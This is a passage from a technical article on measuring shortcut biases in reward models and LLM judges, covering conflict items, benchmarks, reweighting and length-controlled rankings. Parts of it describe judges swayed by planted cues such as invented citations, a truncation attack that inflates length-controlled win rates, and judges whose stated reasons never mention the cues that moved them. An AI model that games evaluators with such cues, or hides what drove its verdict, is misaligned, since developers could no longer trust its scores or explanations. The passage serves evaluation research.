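Human votes can easily have error rates toward the right of this table. In a study by Liu, Zeng and colleagues, people who labeled pairs from preference datasets without help from AI tools agreed with carefully verified labels on 81 percent of objective questions and 76 percent of subjective ones. Nobody has measured the error rate in Arena-StyleConflict this way.

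A rough calculation suggests that label errors could explain part of the low scores, but not all of the shortfall. In the open preference datasets described earlier, people chose the shorter response in roughly 40 percent of pairs. If Arena votes are similar and 20 percent of them are wrong, one-third of all pairs are true conflict items, and one-third of the apparent conflict items are mislabeled. A perfect evaluator would then score 67 percent on the apparent conflict items, twice the five reward models' average of 32.8. If those models are right on 90 percent of true aligned items, their average on true conflict items would be about 44 percent, which is considerably higher than their measured score but still below chance.

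The calculation assumes that voting errors are random, but voters may well share the reward models' bias toward long, formatted answers. That bias would not necessarily make the conflict set cleaner, because it would put fewer errors in the set but also remove true conflict items whenever voters chose the wrong answer for its style.

The obvious remedy is to recheck the labels, and the checkers can concentrate on the apparent conflict items. In a benchmark of 1,000 items with $c = e = 0.05$, they would have 95 items to check, and only two or three true conflict items would be missed among the other 905.

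### Constructed and natural items compared

The main advantage of constructed items like RM-Bench's is that label errors are spread evenly across the Easy, Normal and Hard scores, because each underlying pair appears in all nine cells. If 5 percent of the pairs had the wrong label, a perfect evaluator would score 95 percent on all three, with no gap between Easy and Hard.

Rewriting the responses can introduce errors that affect Easy and Hard pairs unequally. The checks that Liu and colleagues describe for chat apply to the original responses, before GPT-4o shortened them. If GPT-4o drops the inserted error when shortening a wrong answer, only Easy and Normal pairs are affected. If it garbles a correct answer, the label becomes doubtful in two of the three Hard cells. Anyone relying on a small difference between Easy and Hard results would need to check the short versions too.

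The rewriting also changes more than style. In the paper's example about Schrödinger's cat, the Markdown version of the correct answer explains the Geiger counter and the poison, which the plain version leaves out. Short answers necessarily omit even more. A Hard pair in chat may therefore compare a single correct sentence with several paragraphs that contain one wrong detail. If the error is minor, a reader could reasonably find the longer answer more useful. One of the worked examples for inserting errors replaces salt with pepper in a recipe for tomatoes and eggs. RM-Bench always counts the correct answer as better, which makes sense for a test of accuracy but less obviously for a test of overall quality.

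Arena-StyleConflict is more realistic in this respect because its length differences occurred naturally in chatbots' answers to real users. But a vote can reflect tone, layout or agreement with the user as well as correctness, so the label does not show why the shorter answer won. Some questions also have no correct answer, so a reward model that disagrees with a single voter on one of them is not necessarily wrong.

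The natural set also lacks a matching aligned set. The shorter answer wins every pair in it, so a model that always preferred the shorter answer would score 100 percent. Editing RM-Mistral-7B raised its score from 20.3 to 56.1, which could mean that it judges content better or that it now favors short answers. Liu, Miao and colleagues limited this risk by capping how much accuracy an edited model could lose on ordinary preference pairs. An aligned set drawn from the same votes, with the same length ratio but the longer answer as the winner, would directly test whether the edited model favors short answers.

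Neither set covers every shortcut. RM-Bench varies only length and Markdown, and Liu and colleagues mention a reward model that strongly preferred code without explanation, a bias these variations do not test. In natural pairs, many features vary at once, so a low score cannot be attributed to any one of them.

RM-Bench's math and code items may be the closest match to best-of-n selection with a reward model. Both responses come from the same model answering the same prompt, the mistakes are the model's own, and only the style differences are artificial.

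## Language-model judges: planted cues and minimal edits

RM-Bench rewrites whole answers in several styles, but researchers testing judges more often make a small edit to an existing answer. Some edits plant a cue that should not affect the verdict, such as a fake citation in the worse answer. Others change the substance slightly, for example by replacing "some" with "all", so that the verdict should change.

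### Contrast sets and LLMBar

In 2020, Gardner and colleagues proposed contrast sets, in which people who know a task well change a few words in each test item, usually so that the correct label changes. When it does, a model that relies on a surface feature that the edit doesn't change will repeat its old answer and get the new item wrong. Chen and colleagues cite contrast sets as a precursor to their own tests of judges.

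LLMBar (Zeng et al., 2023) tests whether judges can tell an output that follows an instruction from one that does not. It has 100 natural items from existing preference data and 319 adversarial items, in which the wrong output has some superficial appeal, such as a more engaging tone. If all the adversarial items count as conflict items for that appeal, the conflict share is about 0.76, far higher than in most benchmarks.

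*When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement* (Yang, Hou and Yang, 2026) tested newer judges on LLMBar. GLM-5.1 scored 90.0 percent, Qwen3-32B 67.8 and Qwen3-1.7B 46.3. These scores combine 100 natural items with the adversarial ones, but the item counts put limits on adversarial accuracy. GLM-5.1 must have got at least 87 percent of the adversarial items right, even if it made no mistakes on the natural ones. Qwen3-32B got 58 percent of the adversarial items right if it made no mistakes on the natural ones, or 64 percent if it got 80 natural items right.

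The two Qwen models scored almost the same on PandaLM, a broader set of comparisons, with 77.9 percent for the small one and 76.9 percent for the large one. Someone who compared them only on PandaLM would have seen no reason to pay for the larger model, which scored over 21 points higher on LLMBar.

### JudgeBiasBench

In *Toward robust LLM-based judges*, Zhou, Huang and colleagues (2026) built JudgeBiasBench, a benchmark that turns ordinary preference pairs into conflict items for twelve biases. For each bias, they started with 500 human-labeled pairs from HelpSteer3-Preference, a public dataset.

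For seven of the biases, Gemini 2.0 Flash edited both responses in opposite directions, weakening a surface feature in the better one and adding it to the worse one. The features are length, citations, attractive formatting, assertive tone, agreement with the user, cheerful tone and specific-looking detail. The other five edits leave most of the text alone:

- Majority opinion. A note tells the judge that most people prefer the worse response.
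- Apparent reflection. A line such as "let me think about it" appears between the two responses, so the second looks like a considered correction.
- Position. The worse response moves from second place to first.
- Gender and race (two biases). The better response opens with a statement such as "I am a woman".

Gemini 2.5 Pro then rechecked the rewritten pairs and those with identity statements, and the researchers kept only pairs where its preference still matched the human label. This left 4,504 items, of which 3,004 also suit reward models that score one response at a time.

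The main measure is the flip rate, the share of originally correct verdicts that become wrong after the edit. Zhou and colleagues also counted wrong verdicts that became correct, which makes it possible to calculate the net drop in accuracy:

| Evaluator | Accuracy before edits (%) | Flip rate (%) | Net drop in accuracy (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5-Turbo | 69.1 | 35.2 | 21.5 |
| Auto-J-13B | 65.6 | 38.5 | 21.0 |
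| Prometheus-7B-V2.0 | 66.1 | 42.4 | 20.0 |
| Qwen3-8B | 75.8 | 22.2 | 10.3 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 83.4 | 11.8 | 4.9 |
| o4-mini | 83.8 | 12.3 | 4.5 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 83.9 | 10.2 | 2.1 |
| Skywork-Reward-V2-Qwen3-8B | 80.3 | 11.4 | 2.3 |
| Skywork-Reward-V2-Llama-3.1-8B | 83.0 | 11.4 | 1.5 |

For the strongest evaluators, the last two columns suggest very different amounts of bias. In the bottom row, 288 verdicts went from right to wrong and 243 from wrong to right, a difference that chance could explain (p = 0.056). The flip rate probably overstates the bias, because it includes close calls that any rewording might have changed, and because verdicts that start out right can only get worse. The net drop probably understates it, because the benchmark excluded pairs whose edit fooled Gemini 2.5 Pro, which removed some of the hardest conflict items.

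Accuracy before the edits predicted robustness poorly. The reward model Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct-RM-RB2 scored 83.1 percent on the unedited pairs, almost the same as Skywork-Reward-V2-Llama-3.1-8B, but its flip rate was about twice as high (23.3 against 11.4 percent).

The position test shows how an unbalanced set of items can make a judge look more accurate than it is. In the test's unedited version, the better response always comes first, and Qwen3-8B got 86.4 percent right. When the better response came second, 45.8 percent of those correct verdicts became wrong, so its accuracy must have fallen to between 47 and 60 percent.

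Robustness to one cue is weak evidence of robustness to another. Claude 3.7 Sonnet reversed only 1.7 percent of its correct verdicts when the worse response contained specific-looking detail, but 22.1 percent when it had better formatting and 19.5 percent when a majority supposedly preferred it. Reward models had flip rates of 18 to 55 percent for statements about race. But only the better response contained the statement, so the models may have been penalizing an odd opening sentence rather than the identity it named.

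*reWordBench* (Wu, Yasunaga and colleagues, 2025) tested reward models with edits that preserve either the meaning of the text or the ranking of the responses. Even minor edits reduced accuracy substantially, in some cases to well below chance. Accuracy that low means the edits led the model to favor the worse response, since confusion alone would only push accuracy toward chance. Training a reward model to give paraphrases similar scores cut the drop in accuracy roughly in half on RewardBench's harder chat section, and it also helped against other kinds of edits.

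### Cues that judges rarely mention

Some researchers leave both responses unchanged and attach a label to each. Marioriyad, Rohban and Soleymani Baghshah (*The Silent Judge*, 2025) told two judges, GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Flash, that one response was written in 2025 and the other in 1950, then swapped the labels. Other labels attributed the responses to a human, an expert, a language model or an unknown source. The judges compared 100 pairs of factual explanations from ELI5, a dataset of Reddit answers, and 100 pairs of short stories from LitBench. They had to choose one response from each pair and give a brief reason.

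On the factual pairs, GPT-4o chose the first response 72 percent of the time when that response was labeled 2025 and 42 percent when it was labeled 1950, a shift of 30 points. Gemini's shift was 16 points. On the stories, the shifts were 16 points for GPT-4o and 4 for Gemini. Labeling one factual answer as an expert's and the other as from an unknown source shifted GPT-4o's choices by 18 points. Neither judge mentioned a label in any of its reasons.

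These shifts are net figures, so more verdicts may have changed than the shifts suggest. If swapping the labels on 100 pairs changed ten verdicts toward the newer response and six toward the older one, 16 verdicts would have changed, but the shift would be only 4 points. A 4-point shift on 100 pairs is also too small to support much of a conclusion about bias.

*The Judge Who Never Admits* (Marioriyad, Asgari and colleagues, 2026), a larger study, tested six judges and added labels for the author's age, gender, ethnicity and education. The average size of the shift was about 18 points on the factual pairs and 23 on the stories. The judges mentioned the labels in about 10 percent of their reasons on the factual pairs and 2 percent on the stories. Claude 3 Haiku shifted 71 points toward stories labeled as new and never mentioned the date.

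Mentioning a label did not indicate that it had influenced the judge, either. On the factual pairs, Qwen3-235B mentioned the author's ethnicity in 46 percent of its reasons, but its shift was only 3 points. With the date labels, it mentioned the date in 57 percent of its reasons and had a shift of 32 points. A judge's explanations are therefore a poor way to find out which cues affect it, at least when they are as short as these. The required format put the verdict before the reason, so a judge that followed it chose before it explained.

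These labels may not always be irrelevant. A date of 1950 could be a fair reason to doubt a factual answer that the judge can't check, and expertise could be a fair reason to trust one. These reasons are weaker for stories, where everything the judge needs is on the page. Judges in ordinary use often see no such labels, so these experiments measure how suggestible judges are, not how much existing benchmarks overstate their accuracy.

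### Judges that miss real changes

A judge can resist every planted cue and still be useless. If it gave every response the same grade, no label or citation could move it. Chen and colleagues therefore measured two rates for each judge. Invariance, $S$, is the share of edits that should not matter after which the judge keeps its verdict. Sensitivity, $R$, is the share of edits that should matter after which it changes its verdict:

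$$S = \Pr\left[J(x) = J(Tx) \mid T \text{ should not matter}\right]$$

$$R = \Pr\left[J(x) \neq J(Tx) \mid T \text{ should matter}\right]$$

Here $J(x)$ is the judge's verdict on text $x$, and $Tx$ is the text after edit $T$.

The judges had to decide whether scientific claims went beyond their evidence. Some of the edits that should matter widened a claim's scope, for example from "this basin" to "all basins", and others made it more certain, for example by deleting "may" or adding "substantially". The edits that should not matter changed formatting, tone or word order. Three people judged whether the edited sentence in each pair claimed more than the evidence allowed, without knowing which sentence had been edited. The researchers used only edits where the majority agreed with the intended effect, which left 246 that should matter and 96 that should not.

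| Judge | Invariance S (%) | Sensitivity R (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 91.7 | 56.1 |
| Nemotron 3 Nano 30B | 90.6 | 44.7 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite | 96.8 | 40.8 |
| Mistral Small 3.2 24B | 95.8 | 30.9 |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | 90.6 | 24.5 |
| GLM 4.7 Flash | 97.9 | 16.8 |
| Llama 4 Scout | 97.9 | 9.3 |
| Mean | 94.5 | 31.9 |

Llama 4 Scout ties for the highest invariance but has the lowest sensitivity. A test with only planted cues would have ranked it joint first.

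$S$ is high partly because the researchers asked each judge for a graded score and then set the judge's cutoff so that $S$ was at least 90 percent. A looser cutoff would have raised $R$ and lowered $S$. With false alarms held to 10 percent or less, few judges detected many real changes. On average, the judges still responded to 31.9 percent of real changes, against 5.5 percent of harmless ones. They noticed 44.5 percent of the changes that strengthened a quantifier, such as "some" to "all", but only 21.0 percent of the deleted hedges.

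The 94.5 percent figure does not cover changes in length. Chen and colleagues planned to include padding among the harmless edits but dropped it because their annotators disagreed on whether added detail changed a claim. In an early batch of 46 lengthened sentences, a majority of annotators thought the claim had changed in about two-thirds of them. The model that wrote the sentences used phrases such as "as is well known", which assert something new. A benchmark that uses another model to check its edits, as JudgeBiasBench does, could easily miss such changes.

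### Why one number cannot replace the two

Averaging the two rates brings back the mixture problem. If a share $w$ of the edits in a test should not matter, the share of edits a judge handles correctly is

$$A = wS + (1-w)R$$

For the average judge in this study, $A$ is about 50 percent on the study's mix of 96 harmless and 246 meaningful edits. It would be 88 percent on a mix with nine harmless edits for every meaningful one, but a judge that never changed its verdict would score 90 percent on that mix.

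Equal weights don't solve this, because a judge that never changes its verdict and one that always does would both score 50 percent. Chen and colleagues argue that no single number is enough, but their proof is a weaker objection to some summaries than to others. The harmonic mean, for instance, gives both of these useless judges zero. It would still give 48 percent both to a judge with the average rates above and to one with those rates reversed, although one overlooks real overstatements and the other raises many false alarms. Which error is worse depends on what the judge is for.

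Usami, Hara and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Judges Have Dark Current*, found a similar split with a simpler test. They gave a judge two identical copies of an answer and counted how often it preferred one of them. They call such preferences "dark current", after the signal a light sensor produces in the dark. With a strict prompt, Qwen2.5-32B showed no preference in 102 trials. But when the two answers differed, it chose the benchmark's preferred answer only 58.8 percent of the time, largely because it declared 67 ties in 204 verdicts, compared with one tie under a neutral prompt.

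### Strong totals and weak subsets

In another experiment, Usami and colleagues ran a version of Qwen3.5-35B on 485 items from RewardBench 2, showing each pair in both orders. The model passed both of their tests, one for identical copies and one for choosing the preferred answer. The second required the lower bound on its accuracy to be at least 75 percent. With the strict prompt, the model chose correctly in 773 of 970 verdicts (79.7 percent), but in only 58 of 154 (37.7 percent) on precise instruction following.

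The judge was right in 87.6 percent of the remaining verdicts. Precise instruction following made up 16 percent of the items, and a share above roughly 25 percent would have pulled overall accuracy below 75 percent. The mix of categories therefore helped determine whether the judge passed. This does not show that the judge relied on a shortcut, since the split is by category and each category may contain both aligned and conflict items. Some of the misses may also be ties, which count as failures here. With the neutral prompt, the judge got 91 of the 154 right.

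Vaugrante and Hagendorff (2026), in *How Much Do LLM-as-a-Judge Design Choices Matter?*, report an even larger difference between the overall result and the result on a subset. They compared 60 judge designs, combining ten models, three prompts and two levels of reasoning effort. Each design was given a difficult question, the correct answer and an answer by Gemini 3.1 Pro, and judged whether Gemini's answer was correct. With the shortest prompt, accuracy averaged 96.6 percent over all 600 items but 61.8 percent on 47 "ambiguous" ones. Those 47 items, 8 percent of the total, accounted for 88 percent of the errors.

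This is a split by difficulty, not by shortcut. The researchers grouped the items by how far the 60 designs agreed:

| Group | Agreement among designs | Items | Accuracy with the shortest prompt (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full agreement | all | 429 | 100 |
| Near agreement | at least 90%, but not all | 124 | 98.1 |
| Ambiguous | under 90% | 47 | 61.8 |

Low accuracy in the ambiguous group is partly a result of the method, because judges that disagree about an item can't all be right. The 100 percent accuracy in the first group is entirely a result of the method, because the researchers took the majority verdict as the correct label when at least 90 percent of the designs agreed. If a shortcut led all 60 designs to the same wrong verdict on an item, that item would go into the first group and count as a success for every design.

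The overall score still hides how much the judges differ on the ambiguous items. Averaged over all prompts, gpt-oss-120b scored 97.9 percent overall and Gemini 3.7 Flash scored 94.1 percent, but on the ambiguous items they scored 81.4 and 33.7 percent. In 97 percent of its mistakes, Gemini accepted a wrong answer. The researchers suggest that it may favor answers from a related model, though the experiment does not test this.

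Lengthening the prompt changed the kind of mistakes the judges made more than the number. Accuracy went from 96.6 percent with the shortest prompt to 96.0 percent with the longest, while the share of errors that were wrongly accepted answers fell from 81 to 52 percent. That change matters when using a judge to catch bad answers, but the accuracy figure alone does not show it.

### How biased current judges are

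Norman and colleagues found negligible length bias in all 21 of their judges, but studies with planted edits still find some. MiniMax M2.7 was tested in both kinds of study. Norman and colleagues measured a correlation of 0.0004 between its verdicts and the difference in length. Yang and colleagues added innocuous padding to responses in LLMBar and measured a verbosity bias of roughly 0.13 for the MiniMax models. The choice of test items probably explains the difference, as it does with Soumik's padded pairs.

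Position bias gives a similar contrast, partly because researchers measure it in two ways. Norman and colleagues measured the net lean, or how far the win rate of the first response is from 50 percent. Yang and colleagues counted verdicts that change when the responses swap places, as did Yin, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *The Judge Can Debias Itself*:

| Judge | Net lean (points) | Verdicts that change after a swap (%) |
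|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.4 | 12.6 |
| MiniMax M2.7 | 2.0 | 14.7 |
| gpt-oss-120b | 3.7 | 20.0 |

The columns come from different datasets, but they could differ this much even on the same one. A judge that is unsure about close pairs may favor the first response in some and the second in others, and these choices cancel out in the net lean. The net lean matters more for ranking two systems over thousands of pairs, while the share of changed verdicts is more useful for a single decision, such as which answer to keep.

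The newest judges also resist some cues much better than others. Yin and colleagues planted cues in wrong answers and removed them from correct ones. Claude Opus 4.6 chose the correct answer in 99.0 percent of pairs when the wrong one sounded confident, 97.6 percent when it had professional formatting and 94.0 percent when it was longer. But when the wrong answer cited invented studies and institutions, Claude scored only 78.8 percent, and the smaller Gemma 4 26B scored 51.0 percent, close to guessing.

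Difficulty probably doesn't explain the citation result, because the citation and confidence pairs both came from TruthfulQA. Adding a warning about the bias to the prompt also raised Claude's score from 78.8 to 90.6 percent. The warning fixed 62 of Claude's 106 mistakes, while asking Claude to review its verdict afterward fixed only 28. In a typical failed review, Claude identified the citation as fake and the claim as false but still called its verdict unbiased.

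The higher score after a warning could also mean that Claude was penalizing citations in general. The test cannot rule this out because, like Arena-StyleConflict, it has no matching aligned items, which here would be pairs where the correct answer cites a real source.

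## Reweighting test items to a stated mixture

Reweighting changes how much each test item counts toward the score, but unlike planted edits and rewritten responses, it leaves the items themselves unchanged. Anyone who has an evaluator's verdicts and knows whether each item is an aligned or a conflict item can calculate what the evaluator would have scored at a different conflict share.

Suppose a test has conflict share $c$ and no neutral items, and the target share is $t$. Each conflict item gets the weight $t/c$, and each aligned item gets $(1-t)/(1-c)$. The weights average 1 over the whole test, and the weighted score is

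$$A_t = (1-t)\,A_{\text{aligned}} + t\,A_{\text{conflict}}$$

With $c = 0.05$ and $t = 0.50$, a conflict item counts ten times as much as before and an aligned item about half as much. Evaluator X from the earlier example is right on 98 percent of aligned items and 30 percent of conflict items, so its accuracy drops from 94.6 to 64 percent. Evaluator Y, with 88 and 80 percent, drops only from 87.6 to 84 percent.

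Statisticians call these importance weights. *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts* (Sagawa, Hashimoto and colleagues, 2019) uses the same idea in training. A weighted average over one distribution of items equals an ordinary average over another, where each item's probability is proportional to its old probability times its weight. Reweighting a test works only if its conflict items are typical of those in the target mixture. If all the conflict items come from five templates, reweighting to $t = 0.50$ makes half of the score depend on those templates.

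### What reweighting costs

A few heavily weighted items make the score noisier. The usual measure is the effective sample size, which is the number of equally weighted items that would give about the same precision:

$$N_{\text{eff}} = \frac{\left(\sum w_i\right)^2}{\sum w_i^2} = \frac{N}{\dfrac{t^2}{c} + \dfrac{(1-t)^2}{1-c}}$$

For 1,000 items with $c = 0.05$:

| Target share t | Weight of a conflict item | Effective sample size |
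|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 1 | 1,000 |
| 0.10 | 2 | 950 |
| 0.20 | 4 | 679 |
| 0.30 | 6 | 432 |
| 0.50 | 10 | 190 |
| 1.00 | 20 | 50 |

Small shifts in the mixture reduce the effective sample size only slightly, but an even split leaves the equivalent of only 190 items. The formula assumes that verdicts vary equally in both groups, and it somewhat overstates the effective sample size when they vary more on conflict items. An evaluator with 95 percent accuracy on aligned items and 50 percent on conflict items would have a standard error of 3.6 points after reweighting, up from 0.8. The 50 conflict items account for 99 percent of that variance, so adding thousands of aligned items would hardly reduce the error.

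Zou and colleagues instead balanced their test by discarding aligned pairs. In this example, discarding would leave 100 items and a standard error of 3.9 points. Reweighting is slightly more precise, and its result doesn't depend on which aligned items are kept.

Reweighting also magnifies the effect of label errors. In the earlier example, where 5 percent of items are true conflicts and 5 percent of labels are wrong, a perfect evaluator scores 95 percent on the whole test. It matches the label on only half of the apparent conflict items, so giving those items the same total weight as the rest lowers its score to 75 percent.

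### Choosing the target

One possible target is the mixture of cases the evaluator will be used on. The reweighted score then predicts how often the evaluator will be right, as long as that mixture doesn't change. The share of conflict cases in use is hard to estimate, though, because identifying them requires knowing the correct answers, so someone has to label a sample of real comparisons first.

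Equal weights make this estimate unnecessary and make benchmarks with different mixtures easier to compare. An evaluator that only follows the shortcut scores 50 percent, the same as guessing. But an even split is a convention, and the score does not predict accuracy in any particular use.

Worst-group accuracy does not require choosing a mixture. $A_t$ is a straight line in $t$, so its lowest value over all mixtures is at one end, where the test contains only aligned items or only conflict items. Accuracy on any mixture of the two groups is therefore at least the lower of the two group accuracies. The same holds for any number of groups.

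Sagawa and colleagues popularized this measure with the Waterbirds image dataset. They cut birds out of photographs and pasted them onto new backgrounds, putting 95 percent of waterbirds on water and 95 percent of landbirds on land in the training set. The background is the shortcut, and the conflict share is 5 percent. A classifier with ordinary training was 97.3 percent accurate on average but 60.0 percent on its worst group. The smallest group, waterbirds on land, had 56 of the 4,795 training images. If that was also the worst group, its errors lowered the average by less than half a point.

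The test set had equal numbers of each bird on both backgrounds, because a test set with the training proportions would have contained too few conflict images to measure accuracy on them well. To report average accuracy, Sagawa and colleagues weighted each group's accuracy by its share of the training set. An evaluator benchmark could likewise include many conflict items for precision, then weight the results to match the natural mixture.

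They also trained models to do well on the worst group, using a method called group distributionally robust optimization (Group DRO). Ordinary training minimizes the average loss, whereas Group DRO minimizes the highest loss among the groups:

$$\min_\theta \; \max_g \; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim P_g}\left[\ell(\theta;(x,y))\right]$$

Here $\theta$ is the model's parameters, $P_g$ the distribution of group $g$ and $\ell$ the loss. During training, the method keeps a weight for each group and raises it when the group's loss is high. At first this helped little or not at all on two of the three datasets, because the models fit every training group almost perfectly and no group had a high loss left to reduce. It worked once the researchers stopped training early or penalized large parameters more strongly. They compared it with ordinary training and with equal sampling from every group:

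| Dataset | Average: ordinary | Average: equal sampling | Average: Group DRO | Worst group: ordinary | Worst group: equal sampling | Worst group: Group DRO |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | 97.0 | 95.1 | 93.5 | 63.7 | 88.0 | 91.4 |
| CelebA | 94.9 | 92.9 | 92.9 | 47.8 | 83.3 | 88.9 |
| MNLI | 82.8 | 81.2 | 81.4 | 66.4 | 64.8 | 77.7 |

In CelebA, the task is to classify hair color, and gender is the shortcut. In MNLI, the groups combine the label with whether the hypothesis contains a negation word. In all three cases, Group DRO has lower average accuracy than ordinary training.

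Later work found that much simpler balancing does nearly as well. Idrissi, Arjovsky and colleagues (2021), in *Simple data balancing achieves competitive worst-group-accuracy*, tested these three datasets and a set of online comments. Averaged over the four, worst-group accuracy was 73.5 percent with ordinary training, 78.4 with equal sampling, 78.8 after cutting every group to the size of the smallest, and 80.5 with Group DRO. The exception was MNLI, where Group DRO beat the best balancing method by 8.4 points. Discarding data can therefore make sense in training, even though it makes a test less precise. *Why does Throwing Away Data Improve Worst-Group Error?* (2022) proves that discarding data helps in a simplified setting with linear classifiers and heavy-tailed data.

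For evaluators, the more important result is that worst-group test accuracy fell by 10 to 24 points, depending on the method, when Idrissi and colleagues picked training settings by average validation accuracy instead of worst-group validation accuracy. They concluded that knowing the groups matters more for model selection than for training. A developer who picks a reward model by headline accuracy is also selecting without the groups.

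Worst-group accuracy also tends to be too low, because it is the minimum of several noisy estimates. If an evaluator's true accuracy is 90 percent in each of four groups of 50 items, the lowest of its four measured accuracies will average about 85.5 percent. Adding groups increases this bias, so comparisons are fair only between evaluators tested on the same groups.

### Adjusting for length with a regression

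Sorting items into groups discards information, since a response that is 5 words longer goes into the same group as one that is 500 words longer. A regression can use the actual difference in length. The best-known regressions of this kind adjust rankings of policies for the length preference of a judge or of human voters.

AlpacaEval compares a policy's responses to 805 instructions with those of a baseline model. GPT-4 Turbo is the judge, and the policy's score is its win rate. Dubois, Galambosi and colleagues (2024), in *Length-Controlled AlpacaEval*, fitted this model to the judge's verdicts:

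$$P(m \text{ beats } b \text{ on } x) = \sigma\left(\theta_m - \theta_b + \phi_m \tanh\left(\frac{\text{len}_m - \text{len}_b}{\text{sd}}\right) + (\psi_m - \psi_b)\,\gamma_x\right)$$

The logistic function $\sigma$ turns any number into a probability. The $\theta$ terms are the overall strengths of policy $m$ and baseline $b$. The middle term is the effect of length, and $\phi_m$ is its size. In that term, $\text{sd}$ is the standard deviation of the length differences, and tanh flattens very large differences. The last term allows for the difficulty of instruction $x$. The length-controlled win rate is the average predicted probability over all instructions when the length term is set to zero.

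Telling the baseline model to be concise or verbose moved its ordinary win rate between 22.9 and 64.3 percent. After the adjustment, the range was 41.9 to 51.6 percent. The adjustment worked less well for some other models. For the June 2023 version of GPT-4, the gap between concise and verbose prompts was 13.8 points before it and 12.2 after. Part of the remaining gap could reflect a real difference in quality, since a model that tries to be brief may leave out something useful.

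The rank correlation with Chatbot Arena's human votes rose from 0.94 to 0.98 across 38 models, although the evidence for a real increase is modest (p = 0.07). One version of GPT-4, whose responses were much shorter than the baseline's, rose 20 places. Several open models with long responses fell eight places.

Dubois and colleagues also tried the discrete alternative, which gives equal weight to the instructions where the policy's response is longer and those where it is shorter:

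| Method | Correlation with Arena | Variation across length prompts | Gain from a truncation attack (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary win rate | 0.94 | 26% | 0.0 |
| Length-controlled regression | 0.98 | 10% | 8.5 |
| Divided by a function of length | 0.96 | 15% | 3.6 |
| Equal weight to longer and shorter | 0.95 | 15% | 40.8 |

The attack cut GPT-4's responses to a few characters except where GPT-4 clearly beat the baseline at a similar length. With equal weights, a small group of hand-picked wins can then determine half of the score. The regression is also vulnerable because it can attribute the losses to length. Without a penalty on large values of $\phi_m$, the attack raised the win rate from 3.7 to 25.9 percent. With the penalty, the win rate still reached 12.2 percent.

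Liu and colleagues used the adjustment to compare policies trained with different reward models. The better a reward model was at preferring short correct answers to detailed wrong ones in RM-Bench's chat section, the more length control raised its policy's win rate.

Chatbot Arena applies a similar correction to human votes. LMSYS's *Does style matter?* (2024) added four style differences to the Bradley–Terry model that ranks the chatbots:

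$$P(A \text{ beats } B) = \sigma\left(\beta_A - \beta_B + \sum_j \gamma_j Z_j\right), \qquad Z_j = \text{normalize}\left(\frac{f_{j,A} - f_{j,B}}{f_{j,A} + f_{j,B}}\right)$$

The $\beta$ terms are the chatbots' strengths, and $f_j$ is the length of a response or its number of headers, lists or bold elements. The adjusted ranking uses only the $\beta$ terms, as if every $Z_j$ were zero. Grok-2-mini fell from 6th to 18th and GPT-4o-mini from 6th to 11th, while Claude 3 Opus rose from 16th to 10th.

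Length had by far the largest coefficient, at 0.249, compared with 0.031 for lists, 0.024 for headers and 0.019 for bold type. When LMSYS left length out of the model, the three formatting coefficients grew to about two to four times their size because they absorbed part of the effect of length, as expected when shortcuts are correlated. The model does not correct for features it leaves out. LMArena's *Does Sentiment Matter Too?* later added the number of emojis and five levels of sentiment.

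The main objection is that length is sometimes a sign of quality. If a chatbot writes longer answers because it explains its reasoning, and the explanations help, the regression counts part of that benefit as an effect of length and removes it. LMSYS acknowledges this problem and gives nearly the same example. The truncation attack exploits the same problem in reverse. Cutting responses short makes them bad, and the adjustment removes part of the resulting penalty. Dubois and colleagues list the equal-length comparison as a simplifying assumption. Their method's higher correlation with human votes suggests that GPT-4 Turbo gave length too much credit, but it doesn't show that length should get none.

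The objection is weaker for features that can't affect quality. In May 2026, according to Arena's *Leaderboard Changelog*, the site began counting votes from ordinary chats that it had turned into comparisons. These votes favored the response on the left, so Arena added a term to account for that preference. It added another for chatbots from the same company as the one that wrote the earlier turns. The first correction is hard to dispute, but the second is less clearly justified because a user might reasonably prefer a reply that fits the rest of the conversation.

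The same kind of regression could adjust an evaluator benchmark. Let $d$ be the length of the correct response minus the length of the wrong one, and fit

$$P(\text{correct verdict}) = \sigma(a + b\,d)$$

Then $\sigma(a)$ estimates accuracy when the lengths are equal, and $b$ measures how strongly the verdict depends on length. The adjusted score estimates equal-length accuracy, not how far length misleads an evaluator, so two evaluators with the same $a$ would get the same adjusted score even if one had a far larger $b$.

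### A balanced average that did not move

A balanced average can also miss a large change in reliance, as the study of reward models by Wang and colleagues in September 2026 demonstrates. They reweighted training data instead of test items, with a method called patterning:

1. They trained a reward model, based on Gemma 2 9B, on 74,508 preference pairs in the ordinary way.
2. They sampled slightly altered copies of it and recorded each copy's loss on the training pairs and on RM-Bench's Easy, Normal and Hard items.
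3. For each training pair, they calculated how its loss varied with the three benchmark losses. If copies that did well on a pair also tended to do well on Hard items, more weight on that pair should improve Hard accuracy.
4. They set a goal of higher loss on Easy items and lower loss on Normal and Hard ones, and solved for the smallest changes in weights that should achieve it.
5. They trained a new model on the reweighted pairs. About 5 percent of the pairs had negative weights, so the researchers swapped the chosen and rejected responses in those.

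The results, averaged over five runs, were as follows. The last row comes from a version with separate goals for five types of prompt:

| Training | Easy | Normal | Hard | Overall | RewardBench 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 87.6 | 70.6 | 42.4 | 66.9 | 77.4 |
| Reweighted, one goal per difficulty level | 73.6 | 69.1 | 56.6 | 66.4 | 76.0 |
| Reweighted, separate goals by prompt type | 82.0 | 71.2 | 52.6 | 68.6 | 73.1 |

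In the second row, the difference between Easy and Hard shrank from 45 to 17 points, but the overall score fell by only half a point and the Normal score barely changed. An even split of Easy and Hard items would have hidden the change, with scores of 65.0 percent before and 65.1 after. On a test with 90 percent Easy and 10 percent Hard items, the new model would have looked much worse than the old one, at 71.9 percent against 83.1.

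The version of the simple model in which an evaluator tries substance first helps explain this. Let $d$ now be the probability that substance settles the answer, and let $u$ be the probability of siding with the shortcut when it doesn't. Then

$$A_{\text{aligned}} = d + (1-d)\,u \qquad\qquad A_{\text{conflict}} = d + (1-d)(1-u)$$

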